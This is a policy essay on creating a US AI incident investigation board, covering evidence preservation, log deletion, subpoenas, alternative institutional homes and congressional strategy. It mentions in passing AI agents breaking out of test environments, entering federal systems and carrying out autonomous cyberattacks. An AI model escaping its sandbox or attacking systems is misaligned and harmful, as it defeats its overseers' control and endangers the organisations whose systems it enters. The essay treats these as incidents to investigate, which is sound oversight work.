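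Even the right model may behave differently on each run. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment once in 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing at least one break-out in n runs is 1 − 0.999^n, which reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 runs. If each run takes eight hours, that is 24,000 hours of computing on an advanced model. A failure that occurs once in a million runs would require about three million runs. A small public board could not pay for this, so it would need the developer's computers as well as its records. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure programmes in advance so that investigators can work with a model on site.

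The most urgent problem is that developers may delete logs before a board can obtain them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules, according to Ezell and colleagues. Some business customers can arrange for developers to keep nothing. A developer that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the Australian breach on July 19, more than seven weeks before it told Services Australia. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Transocean resisted the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas for about 31 months, longer than any of these periods.

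A subpoena is therefore of little use without a duty to preserve evidence. The record-keeping clause in the AI Kill Switch Act shows how Congress could write such a duty. If it applied to developers directly, it would still hold while a board was dormant, and the next members would have evidence to examine.

The shortage of independent experts is easier to manage. Barring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude most people who have trained a large model. But the five members do not all need that experience, just as an NTSB member does not have to be an aircraft engineer. The board could hire specialists as full-time staff and get the remaining expertise from the developer's engineers, as the NTSB does with manufacturers.

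### Other homes for the work

Putting an AI office inside the NTSB would be the quickest way to get most of the powers an investigator needs. The NTSB already has a statute, an appropriation, subpoenas it can ask a court to enforce and a tested way of working with manufacturers. Congress would have to extend its remit beyond transport and fund computer specialists. The office would be most likely to fail through neglect, because the NTSB is already losing staff and its AI cases would wait after a plane crash. The president can also now dismiss the NTSB's members, and a fight over an AI report could leave aviation without its investigators.

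A state body would be outside a president's control. California is the obvious place for one because it already receives incident reports and several leading developers have their headquarters there. But Congress could take away its authority. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The later FRONTIER Act limits the override to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A state investigator would also struggle to get evidence from federal agencies whose systems an AI agent had entered.

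A president cannot remove the members of a non-profit organisation's board, and groups such as METR already have the expertise. But they depend on the companies for access, and a company could withdraw it just when an investigation became uncomfortable. A contract that every large developer signed in advance, and that none could cancel during an open case, would be much stronger, but developers have little reason to sign one unless a law or their insurers require it.

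Congress could supply the pressure. Under the June draft, organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would audit developers and look for serious incidents, with a penalty of $1 million for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That would give the government influence again, because an administration that disliked an auditor's findings could threaten the auditor's licence.

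An international body would suit incidents that cross borders, and no single government could close it. But it would probably have no way to make a company in San Francisco hand over records. The EU's cyber review mechanism shows how such a body can stay idle when governments must first agree to each review. A treaty modelled on Annex 13 is more promising. National investigators would do the work, and the harmed country would be entitled to take part. Governments have already cooperated on a small scale, as when British and American institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, with the company's consent. To cover American developers, though, the treaty would need an American investigator to join.

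Congress could also put the work in its own audit office, the GAO, whose head a president cannot dismiss. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Buckley* supports this arrangement, but a new majority in Congress could close the office, as one did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Should a board start by executive order?

Opponents of a permanent statutory board can point out that Congress is slow. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even after a law passes, nominations take months and hiring takes longer. The Chemical Safety Board started work eight years after Congress created it.

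They can also argue that a statute would soon be out of date. Its definitions might become outdated, but the evidence an investigator needs has changed less than the models have. Congress could define an AI incident broadly and let the board choose which incidents to investigate. Letting the board update the definition through binding rules for companies would be riskier, because writing such rules is an executive power and would weaken the members' argument against dismissal.

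Duplication is the more serious objection. At the House hearing on December 2, Neil Chilson said that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue AI companies for deceptive practices, according to Johnson. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require notice to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious cases, according to PYMNTS. Three agencies could easily ask a developer for the same logs.

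None of those agencies would have the job of finding the cause and publishing it, so a board would not repeat their work. The burden on companies is real, but Congress could reduce it by having them preserve one certified copy that every investigator uses.

An executive order avoids most of the delay. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its first report little more than a year after Biden ordered its creation. That order still appears to be in force, so the Secretary, now Markwayne Mullin, could restart the board at once. A board created by executive order could also learn what to ask developers for before Congress set its powers in law. England's health investigators did this, working inside the health service for six years before they became a separate statutory body.

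But the cyber board started the same way and lost its members on the day the government changed. DHS proposed a statute for it with more than a year and a half of Biden's term left, but the statute did not pass in time. Lewis's studies also suggest that a statute helps an agency last. A quick start makes sense only if the board's supporters treat the next inauguration as the deadline for passing a statute.

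An AI incident board also needs a president who wants it, and Trump has left the Cyber Safety Review Board empty for almost two years. He could support investigations while opposing AI regulation, because investigations don't impose rules, but he has given no sign that he will.

When a board has no incidents to investigate, Greene thinks it should not look for cases just to appear active, but he notes that few organisations can keep a skilled team waiting for the next one. NTSB staff fill the gaps by following up recommendations, studying accident trends and training people. An AI board's staff could study near misses and agree evidence procedures with developers before either side is under pressure.

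### What a Democratic Congress could change

From January 2027, Democrats will be able to schedule hearings and votes on a board. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican support even to get a bill to the president. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

A spending bill is the more realistic route. Democrats could try to attach an AI board to a package the president needs, like the one that carried the Chemical Safety Board's 2026 funding. Rules in both chambers discourage writing new law into spending bills, though party leaders often get around them.

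A board may not be their priority. Johnson reported that at the December hearing Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for mandatory testing, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has also called on the new Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Standards and evaluators might prevent some incidents, but they would not make anyone responsible for explaining those that still happen.

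No majority in Congress can make a president nominate board members, stop him from dismissing them or make the Justice Department enforce a subpoena. The new committee chairs can do more to secure evidence. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*. A company doesn't have to answer a letter from one senator, but a committee can issue subpoenas. It can also tell developers to preserve the logs and model versions behind the 2026 incidents, and destroying records to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a federal crime. Such a demand needs neither a new law nor the president's signature, and it could keep the evidence intact until there is a board to examine it.
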